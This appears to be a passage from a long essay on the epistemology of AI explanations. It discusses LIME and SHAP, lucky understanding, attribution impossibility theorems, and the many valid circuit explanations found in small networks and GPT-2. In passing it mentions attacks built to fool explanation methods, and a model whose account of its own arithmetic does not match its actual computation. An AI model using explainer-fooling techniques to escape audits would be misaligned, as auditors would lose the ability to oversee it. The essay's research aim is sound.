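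One remedy is for designers to make clear when they are offering advice and not an explanation of the decision. A bigger change would be to adopt multiple-model idealization, in which scientists use several models that each capture one aspect of a thing. Chemists, for example, use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations could be used together in this way, and each would have less demanding rules to satisfy. Using them together would also make them harder to fool, since attacks designed for LIME were ineffective against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

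The $x^2$ model shows how this might help. If $x$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the expected output when $x$ is unknown is 4/3. At $x = 0$ the output is 0, so SHAP gives $x$ a contribution of −4/3, while LIME gives it a weight of zero. A user who sees both numbers can at least tell that the zero does not fully describe how the output depends on $x$. But Sullivan points out that nobody has a rule for combining explanations that conflict, and that several at once can confuse and overload people, so this remedy may suit only engineers who are auditing a model. She also considers whether methods like LIME follow a new practice, since they focus on a single case while scientists usually look for generalities. If so, their designers would still have to justify the practice.

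### Knowing where an explanation departs from the model

Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that methods such as LIME and SHAP can give understanding despite their inaccuracy if people keep an "awareness of departure", which means recognising where and how the explanation differs from the model. Oh uses the term "bounded factivity" for the general position that explanations are true within limits that people explicitly acknowledge. Oh also argues that people should draw testable predictions from explanations and state the conditions under which they hold.

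An example from Carter and Gordon shows why it might matter so much whether someone knows that a theory is false. Helena studies Ptolemy's astronomy and gets a perfect exam score. If she knows that the Earth moves, she holds true beliefs such as "according to Ptolemy, the Sun revolves around the Earth". If she thinks Ptolemy was right, her central beliefs are false, and on Carter and Gordon's view she does not understand even the Ptolemaic theory. Similarly, a LIME user can correctly believe that "according to a straight line fitted near zero, $x$ has no effect", but would be wrong to conclude that $x$ has no effect. Carter and Gordon also imagine a Helena who withholds judgement while she waits for more evidence. They credit her only with a dispositional understanding, which becomes active once she takes the correct view of whether the theory is true. A careful user with an unchecked explanation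 is in much the same position.

Oh also replies directly to Rudin, arguing that a simple, readable model only approximates the world, so people who accept one have no grounds for rejecting explanations that approximate a black box. The parallel holds for learning about the world, but not for explaining why a decision was made. A readable model that made the decision contains the actual reasons for it, even if the model represents the world crudely.

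Oh's own interest is in learning about the world, and the main example comes from diabetes research. Klein and colleagues trained models on images of pancreas tissue and used several explanation methods to see which structures the models relied on. This led them to measure the distance between islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, and nearby fat cells. The distance was significantly shorter in people with type 2 diabetes. That finding depends on the measurements, so it would hold even if the explanations of the models were inaccurate. It is good evidence that an inaccurate explanation could lead researchers to a truth about a disease, but it doesn't show how well anyone understood the models.

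Oh concedes that bounded factivity does not yet have measurable criteria, such as how tight the limits must be. Even clearly stated limits may not be enough, because a user who reads that LIME fitted its line between −0.1 and 0.1 still has to run the model at $x = 2$ to find out whether the zero holds there.

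## Philosophical arguments on whether understanding needs evidence of accuracy

Suppose this user never runs the model at $x = 2$, and the model really does ignore $x$. Her belief about the model is then true only by luck, because LIME would have given the same zero for $x^2$. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, meaning that a person's belief is true but could easily have been false, given how she formed it. Most agree that such luck rules out knowledge, but they disagree about whether it also rules out understanding. The answer matters for the many AI explanations that may well be accurate but that nobody has checked.

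### Lucky readers and burning houses

Kvanvig argues that understanding a subject requires true central beliefs about it, but that it doesn't matter how a person came by them. In his 2003 example, someone learns from a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything she learns is true, and she sees how the facts fit together. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked one of those. Kvanvig says that she lacks knowledge but still understands, because once the beliefs are true, understanding depends only on grasping the connections among them. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, objects that Kvanvig doesn't make clear where the luck lies. The reader might have found a good book among bad ones, or the book itself might be unreliable and happen to be right.

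The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks that whether someone who is correct by luck has understanding depends on the kind of luck. Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, describes Pritchard's two versions of a house fire. In the first, Nero comes home to find his house burning and asks a firefighter why. She correctly blames a faulty breaker box, but many people nearby are dressed as firefighters for a party and would have given him a wrong answer. Pritchard calls this environmental luck, and he says that Nero understands why his house is burning but does not know why. In the second, Nero unwittingly asks one of the partygoers, who happens to give the right answer. This is intervening luck, because chance comes between the fact and Nero's belief about it, and Pritchard thinks that it rules out both understanding and knowledge.

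Explanation methods can put a user in either position. LIME has a good record on simple classifiers, so it resembles the real firefighter in those cases, even if the user could just as easily have picked a worse tool. Claude's account of its own addition is more like the partygoer's answer. The model learned that account by imitation, so it would probably have produced the same account however it had added the numbers. On Pritchard's view, a user who believed the account would not have understood how Claude added, even if Claude had in fact carried the 1.

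Some philosophers also think that people can understand something despite intervening luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Morris argues that people can gain understanding from a source that lacks it. If so, AI users could gain understanding from an attribution map even though the software that produces it presumably understands nothing. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately without believing it, and her students may understand it although she does not. But she teaches reliably, so her case doesn't support relying on an unreliable method. Rohwer observes in *Lucky understanding without knowledge* that the standard cases against lucky understanding involve only people who got all their information from a bad source, whereas scientists often pool information from different sources.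 An analyst who combines a doubtful map with sound knowledge of the training data does the same, so it is much less obvious that she fails to understand.

### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

Grimm argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so luck damages understanding whenever it damages knowledge. He imagines that the CIA drugs Albert, who then hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking over a vase, just as the dog is really doing so. Grimm thinks Albert does not understand why the vase fell, even though his explanation is right, because the drug could as easily have shown him a cat. Grimm raises the same problem for readers of a badly researched book. If the author inferred a theory of Comanche success from a single case, the author does not understand that success even if the theory is true, and Grimm finds it hard to see how readers could.

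Luck in finding a good source among bad ones is less harmful. In a case that Grimm borrows from John Hawthorne, six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books is right. Hawthorne reports that when he asks people which child knows the capital, they choose the one who read that it was Vienna. Grimm concludes that someone can have both knowledge and understanding despite this kind of luck. He and Pritchard can therefore agree that Nero understands the fire after talking to the real firefighter, and disagree only about whether Nero also knows what caused it.

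Grimm also argues that someone can know an explanation is true without understanding. Suppose a mechanic tells you that your car's gauges are dead because of a bad ignition switch. You have good reason to believe this, but you may have no idea how the switch affects the gauges. Understanding requires grasping that connection, which Grimm describes as the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who accepts an auditor's verified finding about a model purely on trust may be in the same position.

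In *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, Khalifa (2013) emphasises a different ability, ruling out rival explanations. He compares Tommy, who can recognise real firefighters but would believe any explanation of a fire they gave him, with Mira, who cannot recognise firefighters but can tell a correct explanation of the fire from an incorrect one. Khalifa thinks Mira's claim to understand is much more secure. Most users of AI explanations are like Tommy at best, because they may have chosen a respected method but could not tell whether a particular explanation it produced was wrong.

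Khalifa's main example is a fire investigator, Fiona, who examines the embers of Nero's house and correctly blames the breaker box. A grounding wire also shorted at the same moment. The short did not cause the fire, but if it had, Fiona would have found the same evidence and still blamed the breaker box. Khalifa argues that her method is unreliable because it could not rule out an explanation that might easily have been true, and that any understanding she has is inferior to that of an investigator who could exclude the wire. The LIME user with the zero weight is in the same position as Fiona.

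Belkoniene replies that Fiona's problem may be carelessness rather than luck, since an experienced investigator should have thought of the wire. In his version of the story, Fiona knows about a city program to fit every house with wires that cannot short, but she doesn't know that the workers missed Nero's house, so she has good reason to ignore the wire. Her colleague Carmen, who knows about the old wiring, uses a voltmeter to rule it out as the cause. Belkoniene thinks that the two understand the fire equally well, because learning about a wire that played no part in the fire would add nothing to Fiona's grasp of what caused it.

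This is persuasive about the revised Fiona, but it applies poorly to most AI users. Fiona had good, specific evidence against the rival explanation, and her only bad luck was that one house was an exception. A user who has read even a little about LIME knows that a zero weight can hide a large effect, and usually has no evidence that it doesn't in their case. Belkoniene's own standard is whether the person can rationally expect the explanation to be right, and this user often cannot.

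### Three readers of one map

Suppose three hospitals each have their own network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Vera, Luke and Mona, one at each hospital, run the same attribution method on the same X-ray and by coincidence get identical maps. The maps highlight the small letter that radiographers place in the image to mark the left side. All three conclude that their network relies on this marker instead of the patient's lungs. Vera and Luke are right, but Mona is wrong, because her network relies on the lungs. Only Vera has tested her conclusion. She swapped markers between X-rays of sick and healthy patients, and her network's output changed far more than when she swapped other patches of the same size.

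Vera and Luke can do many of the same things, such as predicting that covering the marker will change the output and improving their networks by retraining them on images without markers. Luke might therefore score as well as Vera on a test of abilities. Mona would predict the wrong result and might discard a sound network. Vera and Luke differ in how they can answer a colleague who suggests that the network really relies on the edges of the image. Vera has a result that counts against this, while Luke can only point to the map again.

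What they are entitled to claim depends on their evidence. Suppose that maps like this one have been right about 60% of the time, that Vera's test gives a positive result for 95% of networks that rely on the marker, and that it does so for 10% of those that do not. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the network relies on the marker and $E$ the positive result. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.57}{0.61} \approx 0.934.$$

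Vera can claim with about 93% confidence that her network relies on the marker. Luke and Mona can each claim only that theirs may do so, with 60% confidence, and they cannot defend even that figure if nobody has measured the method's record. Luke cannot tell his situation from Mona's. They have the same map and perhaps the same feeling of understanding, and Mona could support her belief with any argument that Luke could give for his.

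Philosophers would judge Luke's understanding differently:

| View | Does Luke understand why his network gave its output? |
|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Yes, if he grasps how the marker affects the output. The lack of a check makes no difference. |
| Pritchard | Yes, if the method is a good one that he was lucky to choose. No, if the method is bad and was right by chance. |
| Grimm | Not from a bad method. From a good one he may, and then he may also know. |
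| Khalifa | At best less well than Vera, because he cannot rule out rival explanations. |
| Belkoniene | As well as Vera, if his luck is only environmental and he had good reason to expect the map to be right. |

Much depends on how often a method has to be accurate. Grimm calls a source good if it is more likely than not to be accurate, so a method that is right 60% of the time would narrowly qualify, though he allows for a different threshold.

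Kvanvig's verdict is the most generous of these, but he would credit Luke with understanding only because the map is accurate, and Luke cannot establish that without a test like Vera's. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it, which would mean that Luke could tell by introspection whether he understands. Grimm answers her with the example of a broken refrigerator. You find that it is warm, notice that someone has unplugged it, and think you understand why it stopped working. In fact a short circuit broke it, and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire. Like Mona's, your false explanation would feel just as illuminating as a true one.

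### Unchecked explanations as hypotheses

Luke and Mona could avoid the problem by treating the map as a suggestion to test. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists give reasons to accept it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring on other evidence, so the unreliability of dreams does not count against it. The philosopher Carlos Zednik has similarly defended AI explanations as tools for exploration, and some model auditors and mathematicians studying knots have used them this way.

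Accuracy still matters for exploration, because tests take time. If 60% of a method's suggestions are right, an analyst needs fewer than two tests on average to find a true one. If only 5% are right, she needs twenty, and she might do better without the method.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that AI explanations can contribute to real scientific understanding, provided that researchers make them testable. They compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in 1979. With enough effort, a biologist can invent an evolutionary benefit for any trait, so a story's plausibility is poor evidence that it is true. Boge and Mosig want researchers to test such stories against new data rather than dismiss them all, and they want the same for AI explanations.

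A useful test has to separate an explanation from its rivals. To make this precise, they adopt a measure of explanatory power from Schupbach and Sprenger. Leaving the background evidence implicit, the power of hypothesis $H$ to explain evidence $E$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}.$$

It runs from 1, when $H$ explains $E$ perfectly, to −1, when $H$ would perfectly explain the absence of $E$. New evidence can rule out one of two rival hypotheses if both explained the earlier evidence, they cannot both be true, and one scores close to 1 on the new evidence while the other scores close to −1. If Vera's test had been negative, the probability that her network relied on the marker would have dropped to 0.077. The hypothesis that it relies on the marker therefore scores $(0.934 - 0.077)/(0.934 + 0.077) \approx 0.85$, and the hypothesis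 that it does not scores about −0.87. The map could not distinguish the two hypotheses in this way, because all three analysts got the same map.

The history of scurvy shows the risk of relying on something that works without knowing why it works. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy began giving them to all sailors in the 1790s. But for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody could explain why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it much less effective, and West Indian limes were a poor substitute for lemons. These failures made sense only after researchers identified vitamin C as the cure. Luke's map might work just as well for a while, but he would not know under what conditions to stop relying on it.

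However, requiring explanations to be testable is weaker than requiring them to be tested. Luke's and Mona's explanations are equally testable, and both remain hypotheses until somebody tests them as Vera did. Boge and Mosig clearly want explanations to be tested, but a journal or regulator that asked only for testability would treat Luke's and Mona's alike.

### From a verified model to the world

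Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in explanations of the world, which researchers seek by studying the patterns a model has found. In particle physics, for example, researchers removed certain physical information from a network's data, and the network's performance collapsed. This was good evidence that the network had been using the information, but it did not show how. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case. It predicts very well, but its predictions do not explain why proteins fold as they do. Researchers did learn something from the system's confidence scores about how flexible different parts of a protein are, but only by comparing the scores with physical simulations.

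Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists always need such outside evidence. They describe the usual reasoning as a chain,

$$f \xleftarrow{\;\phi\;} h^* \xleftarrow{\;E\;} g^*,$$

in which $f$ is the phenomenon, $h^*$ is a model trained to predict it, $g^*$ is an explanation of the model, and each arrow means "approximates". Reliability concerns the link $\phi$: the model's predictions match what happens, which is a reason to believe them. Faithfulness concerns the link $E$, between the explanation and the model. Scientists often want to conclude something else, namely that the phenomenon has the causes or mechanism that the explanation describes. Oh and Jin say that this does not follow, however reliable the model and however faithful the explanation, because neither standard takes the structure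 of the phenomenon into account.

Their simplest case comes from a real study, in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on side markers, and the researchers verified this explanation with a swap test like Vera's. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease. They helped only because images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Nothing in the maps distinguished the markers from real signs of disease, so the researchers needed knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from to tell them apart.

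Testing at new hospitals exposed this shortcut, but it would not expose one that works at every hospital. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones when technicians take the X-ray, a network that detects posture and a network that detects disease will make the same predictions on every image that anyone collects. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but researchers would have to create it, for instance by editing an existing image. To do so, they would already need to know which changes to the image correspond to disease.

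Oh and Jin argue that the gap remains even for a perfect model with no shortcuts. Suppose an old cash register adds by carrying the 1, and two networks are trained to predict its totals. Both are always right, but one learns to carry while the other combines a rough estimate with the last digit, as Claude does. A faithful explanation of each is true of that network, but only the first explanation is also true of the register. A scientist who has the network that carries, and infers that the register carries too, is right by luck, because with the other network she would have had equally good grounds for a false conclusion. Kvanvig might still say that she understands the register. Whether or not he is right, Oh and Jin's point holds that reliability and faithfulness do not justify her belief.

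Their argument works better for mechanisms than for counterfactual relations, which they also count as structure. If a model predicted crop yields correctly for every amount of fertiliser a farmer could apply, a faithful account of how its output changes with fertiliser would also be true of the crops, however the model worked internally. But past harvests could not show that a model was this accurate, because farmers who use more fertiliser may also have better soil. Showing it would take field experiments, which Oh and Jin would count as outside evidence.

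Reliabilists think beliefs are justified if they come from a reliable process, so they might object that a good track record is enough. Oh and Jin cite the philosopher Juan Durán for this position and accept it for predictions. For example, a shopkeeper can trust either network's totals without knowing how the register works. Oh and Jin reject the position only for claims about mechanism, because the track record would be the same if the mechanism were different.

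Another reply is that scientists could design the model so that it must work the same way as the phenomenon. For instance, engineers could build a network that must add column by column and carry digits. A faithful explanation of the network would then correctly attribute carrying to the register, but only because the engineers had built in that assumption. The network would still not reveal that the register uses gears to perform each step.

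Oh and Jin therefore reject what they call the strong reading of the chain, that it explains how a phenomenon actually comes about (a how-actually explanation), but accept a weak reading, that it explains how the phenomenon might come about (a how-possibly explanation). Even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support for scientists to take it seriously, because a faithful description of a model may only capture accidents of its training data. The explanation has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-known systems, or be testable on the phenomenon itself.

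They do not settle what counts as good corroboration. Boge and Mosig require evidence predicted by the proposed mechanism and ruled out by its rivals, which is a reasonable start. In the diabetes research, the measurements did not show whether the short distance between islets and fat cells contributes to the disease or results from it, and a more faithful explanation of the model would not have shown this either. To find out, researchers would have to change the distance or follow people from before they became ill.

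## Proofs and exhaustive counts of explanations that fit the same behaviour

Vera could check her map because the rival explanations predicted different results from swapping the markers. But explanations can give different numbers without contradicting each other. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income ($x_1 = 1$) and a clean credit record ($x_2 = 1$), so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. For an applicant with both, the output is 1, and three ordinary ways of calculating each feature's contribution give three different answers.

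Shapley values depend on a baseline, which supplies the value of any feature treated as unknown. If the baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with neither feature, whichever feature is added first changes nothing, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature is added second in half of the orderings, so each receives 1/2. If the baseline is (0, 1), an applicant with a clean record but no income, income raises the output from 0 to 1 in either ordering and the record never changes it, so income receives 1 and the record receives 0. Another method starts from the actual applicant and removes one feature at a time. Removing either lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both features score 1.

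| Question | Income | Credit record |
|---|---|---|
| How should the two features share the rise from an applicant with neither? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How should they share the rise from an applicant with only a clean record? | 1 | 0 |
| How far does the output fall if the applicant loses this feature alone? | 1 | 1 |

All three rows are true of the model, because they answer different questions. Scores that divide credit for the output would have to add up to 1, but the scores in the last row add up to 2 because they describe two separate changes to the applicant. Two analysts would have incompatible explanations if both calculated Shapley values against (0, 0) and only one of them got 3/4 and 1/4. Software often shows the scores without the question they answer. The 0 for the credit record can then mislead a user, as LIME's zero weight for $x^2$ did, because the bank would have refused the same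 applicant without a clean record.

### What attributions leave open

Integrated Gradients is another popular attribution method. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input $x$ and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

For the loan model, it gives the same values as the Shapley calculation with either baseline. Both methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the output's rise from the baseline. Both are also linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

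Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves around an input. A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(t) = t \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(t) = 4t - 3t^2.$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces both attributions to be 1. But raising the input to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.77. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the attribution whether a small increase would raise the output, and that the rule answers "yes" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1. It is then right about $f$ with probability $p$ and right about $g$ with probability $1-p$. If sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct "yes"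 over all the models where "yes" is right, and specificity is the same for "no", then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because one can build such models by adding curves like these together.

The theorems assume that the user asks about a neighbourhood of the input, and that the possible models include ones that behave differently there and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The results cover two common uses of attributions: recourse, where an applicant wants to know which change would help, and the search for spurious features, such as the snow in the husky photographs.

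The problem does not arise for linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere and the attribution reveals it. The gradient also gives the effect of very small changes. At $t=1$ it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to test it. This can take many runs if the behaviour is rare. If a feature matters in only 1% of the neighbourhood, 300 random trials have about a 5% chance of missing it, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

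These worst-case results show that any given rule fails on some models, but not how common such models are among trained networks. They also don't make the attributions false, since an attribution of 1 correctly measures the rise from the baseline.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, which means that they carry nearly the same information. They checked the work with 305 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. If a dataset records height in both inches and centimetres, two equally accurate models may rely on different columns, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes when the developer retrains. A stable ranking will misdescribe one of the models, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete because it leaves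 the pair unranked. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. That is sensible for learning about the data, but an applicant wants to know about the particular model that rejected her.

### Every explanation of a small network

Attributions describe how inputs relate to outputs but do not settle what computation connects them. Mechanistic interpretability studies that computation directly, by looking at circuits and the algorithms they carry out. Researchers in this field commonly write as if each behaviour had only one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by building networks small enough that they could list and check the candidate explanations.

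The term identifiability comes from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of validity. Two explanations count as incompatible here if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. They might name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The main example is a network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the question is which gates it uses and where they are.

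The first search strategy, *where-then-what*, begins by looking for a circuit that can do the task without the rest of the network. For a set of $n$ inputs, a circuit $S$ of network $g$ has the error

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)],$$

which is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. A circuit with zero error is perfect. The researcher then labels each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. The labels are consistent if applying the gate to the labelled inputs always gives the same result as running the network and labelling the neuron afterwards.

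Different explanations can be consistent with the same behaviour. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts activations above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if the cutoff is 0.7. Both labels fit the neuron perfectly, and each limits how the researcher can label the neurons that come after it.

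In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The true number is larger, because they did not consider gates spread over several neurons.

The other strategy, *what-then-where*, starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Suppose the algorithm computes XOR ("A or B, but not both"), and certain neurons seem to hold the step "both". On the input (0, 1), the algorithm outputs 1. The researcher overwrites those neurons with the activations they had on (1, 1), where "both" was true. The output should then change to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm implies. Under the study's assumptions, a network of this depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR. Méloux and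 colleagues tried only two on this network, and both had mappings from steps to neurons with perfect IIA. They found 159 such mappings in total, even after discarding those that another one subsumed.

IIA is a demanding test because a mapping must predict both ordinary outputs and the effects of interventions. But a perfect score does not verify an explanation if many incompatible explanations also get one. If exactly one of the 159 mappings were correct and we had no other reason to favour any of them, each would have about a 0.6% chance of being correct.

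As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation, and the team searched only the sparser circuits in the larger networks. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

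Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once. The networks had three neurons per hidden layer and computed between one and six gates, and the count fell significantly up to four. The team had expected this, since a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. Large models learn many tasks, so the effect may reduce the number of explanations for them too, but it isn't clear how far it extends. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any.

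The totals can overstate how much these explanations conflict. All 85 circuits may be able to compute XOR by themselves, and they conflict only if each is presented as the way the network computes XOR. Similarly, the neuron that looks like both an OR gate and an AND gate has three levels, so "it counts how many inputs are 1" would cover both labels. Méloux and colleagues ruled out such descriptions by allowing only two values per gate. That was a fair choice for a test of identifiability, but it means that some of the multiple explanations result from the limited vocabulary rather than the network.

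### Whether one explanation is needed

Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation, and Méloux and colleagues discuss several possibilities. If people want predictions, any explanation that predicts well is enough. But for XOR, a list of the four inputs and their outputs also predicts perfectly, so good predictions alone are a weak reason to study circuits.

Someone who wants to control the network needs an explanation that predicts the effects of interventions, but several incompatible mappings might predict the effects of the tested interventions equally well. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate in which critics warned that overwriting activations can switch on normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. The method's defenders replied partly that its explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation. This is a good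 reply if the only goal is to steer the model in the ways tested. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting one circuit, because another circuit may still produce it.

People also want a sense of understanding, and psychologists have found that people prefer a single coherent story. A researcher who finds one XOR circuit may feel that she understands the network, then lose that feeling on seeing the other 84. Her circuit is as accurate as before, so her feeling depended partly on not having looked for alternatives.

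Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists use both and don't regard this as a crisis.

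### Two sources of multiplicity

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Underspecification means the observations do not contain enough information to choose between the explanations. For example, the attribution of 1 fits both functions $f$ and $g$. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour.

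A network could copy its input to two neurons and output 1 if either neuron is on. A circuit through the left neuron reproduces every output, and so does a circuit through the right one. The circuits are mirror images, so we can't choose between them by size. Switching off either neuron by itself leaves the output unchanged, which contradicts the claim that the network relies on that neuron alone. The remaining explanation, that either neuron is enough, was not among the original candidates.

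Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting which explanations they accept, for example by penalising complexity. To deal with overdetermination, they have to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

The paper makes this precise by treating an explanation $e$ as a device for answering questions about a system $\mathfrak{C}$. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr],$$

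where $\mu$ says which questions matter and how much, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference. An interpretability task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared unimportant. If some explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can never make the task more identifiable, because every explanation that was perfect before will still be perfect.

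When several explanations fit the same behaviour equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set instead of whichever one the software found. This would be more honest, but a person cannot understand a list of 45,543 interpretations. A more useful report might describe what all the explanations have in common and where they differ.

### Circuits in language models

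XOR networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might not have the same problem. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Their main task was indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They looked for a strict kind of circuit, called a sheaf, that can do the task when every connection outside it is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

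This produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. In 20 searches, the circuits averaged over 99% accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appeared in all of them. The team found similar pairs for the other standard tasks they tried.

The small overlap may still be important. Among the 11 shared connections, Chen and colleagues found three that achieved 86.7% accuracy without the rest of the model. Removing any one of these from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, even with every other connection still active. When the team prohibited the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find good ones when the team divided the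 sentences into two groups by the order of the names. Chen and colleagues conclude that the three connections look essential only because the standard task combines two different tasks. That interpretation is reasonable, but for the task as researchers usually define it, the results suggest a small common core with many possible additions, rather than many independent mechanisms.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why low-overlap circuits exist. They assume that the contributions of individual connections to the model's output scores combine roughly linearly, and that the right answer leads by some margin $\gamma$. If a change moves every score by less than $\gamma/2$, the answer stays the same. They conclude that two circuits with little overlap will both preserve accuracy if their total contributions nearly match.

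To argue that such matches exist, the proof uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share one. The pigeons are circuits with $s$ connections chosen from $E$, and the holes are ranges of output scores of width $\delta$. Two circuits must fall in the same hole if

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D},$$

where $B$ is the largest contribution a connection can make and $D$ is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of scores recorded for each. A stronger version of this condition guarantees that two circuits in the same hole have little overlap.

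This argument shows how multiplicity could arise, but the evidence that it does arise comes from the experiments. The proof counts one connection for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward block, so it has 156 connections and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. The right-hand side is at least $2^D$, so the inequality can hold only if $D$ is below 156, which allows at most 77 prompts with two scores each. The experiments divided the model more finely, with about 32,500 connections, which makes this limit less severe. A bigger gap is that two circuits in the same hole agree with each other but may both disagree with the model. The proof rules this out by assuming that each circuit's scores stay close to the model's.

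### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with different connections might still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in which a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They varied how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

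Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the misleading appearance that models copy rare words in a special way. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and looked different. But when the team tested the circuits on one another's words, connections that had appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also indicated that the activations were interchangeable.

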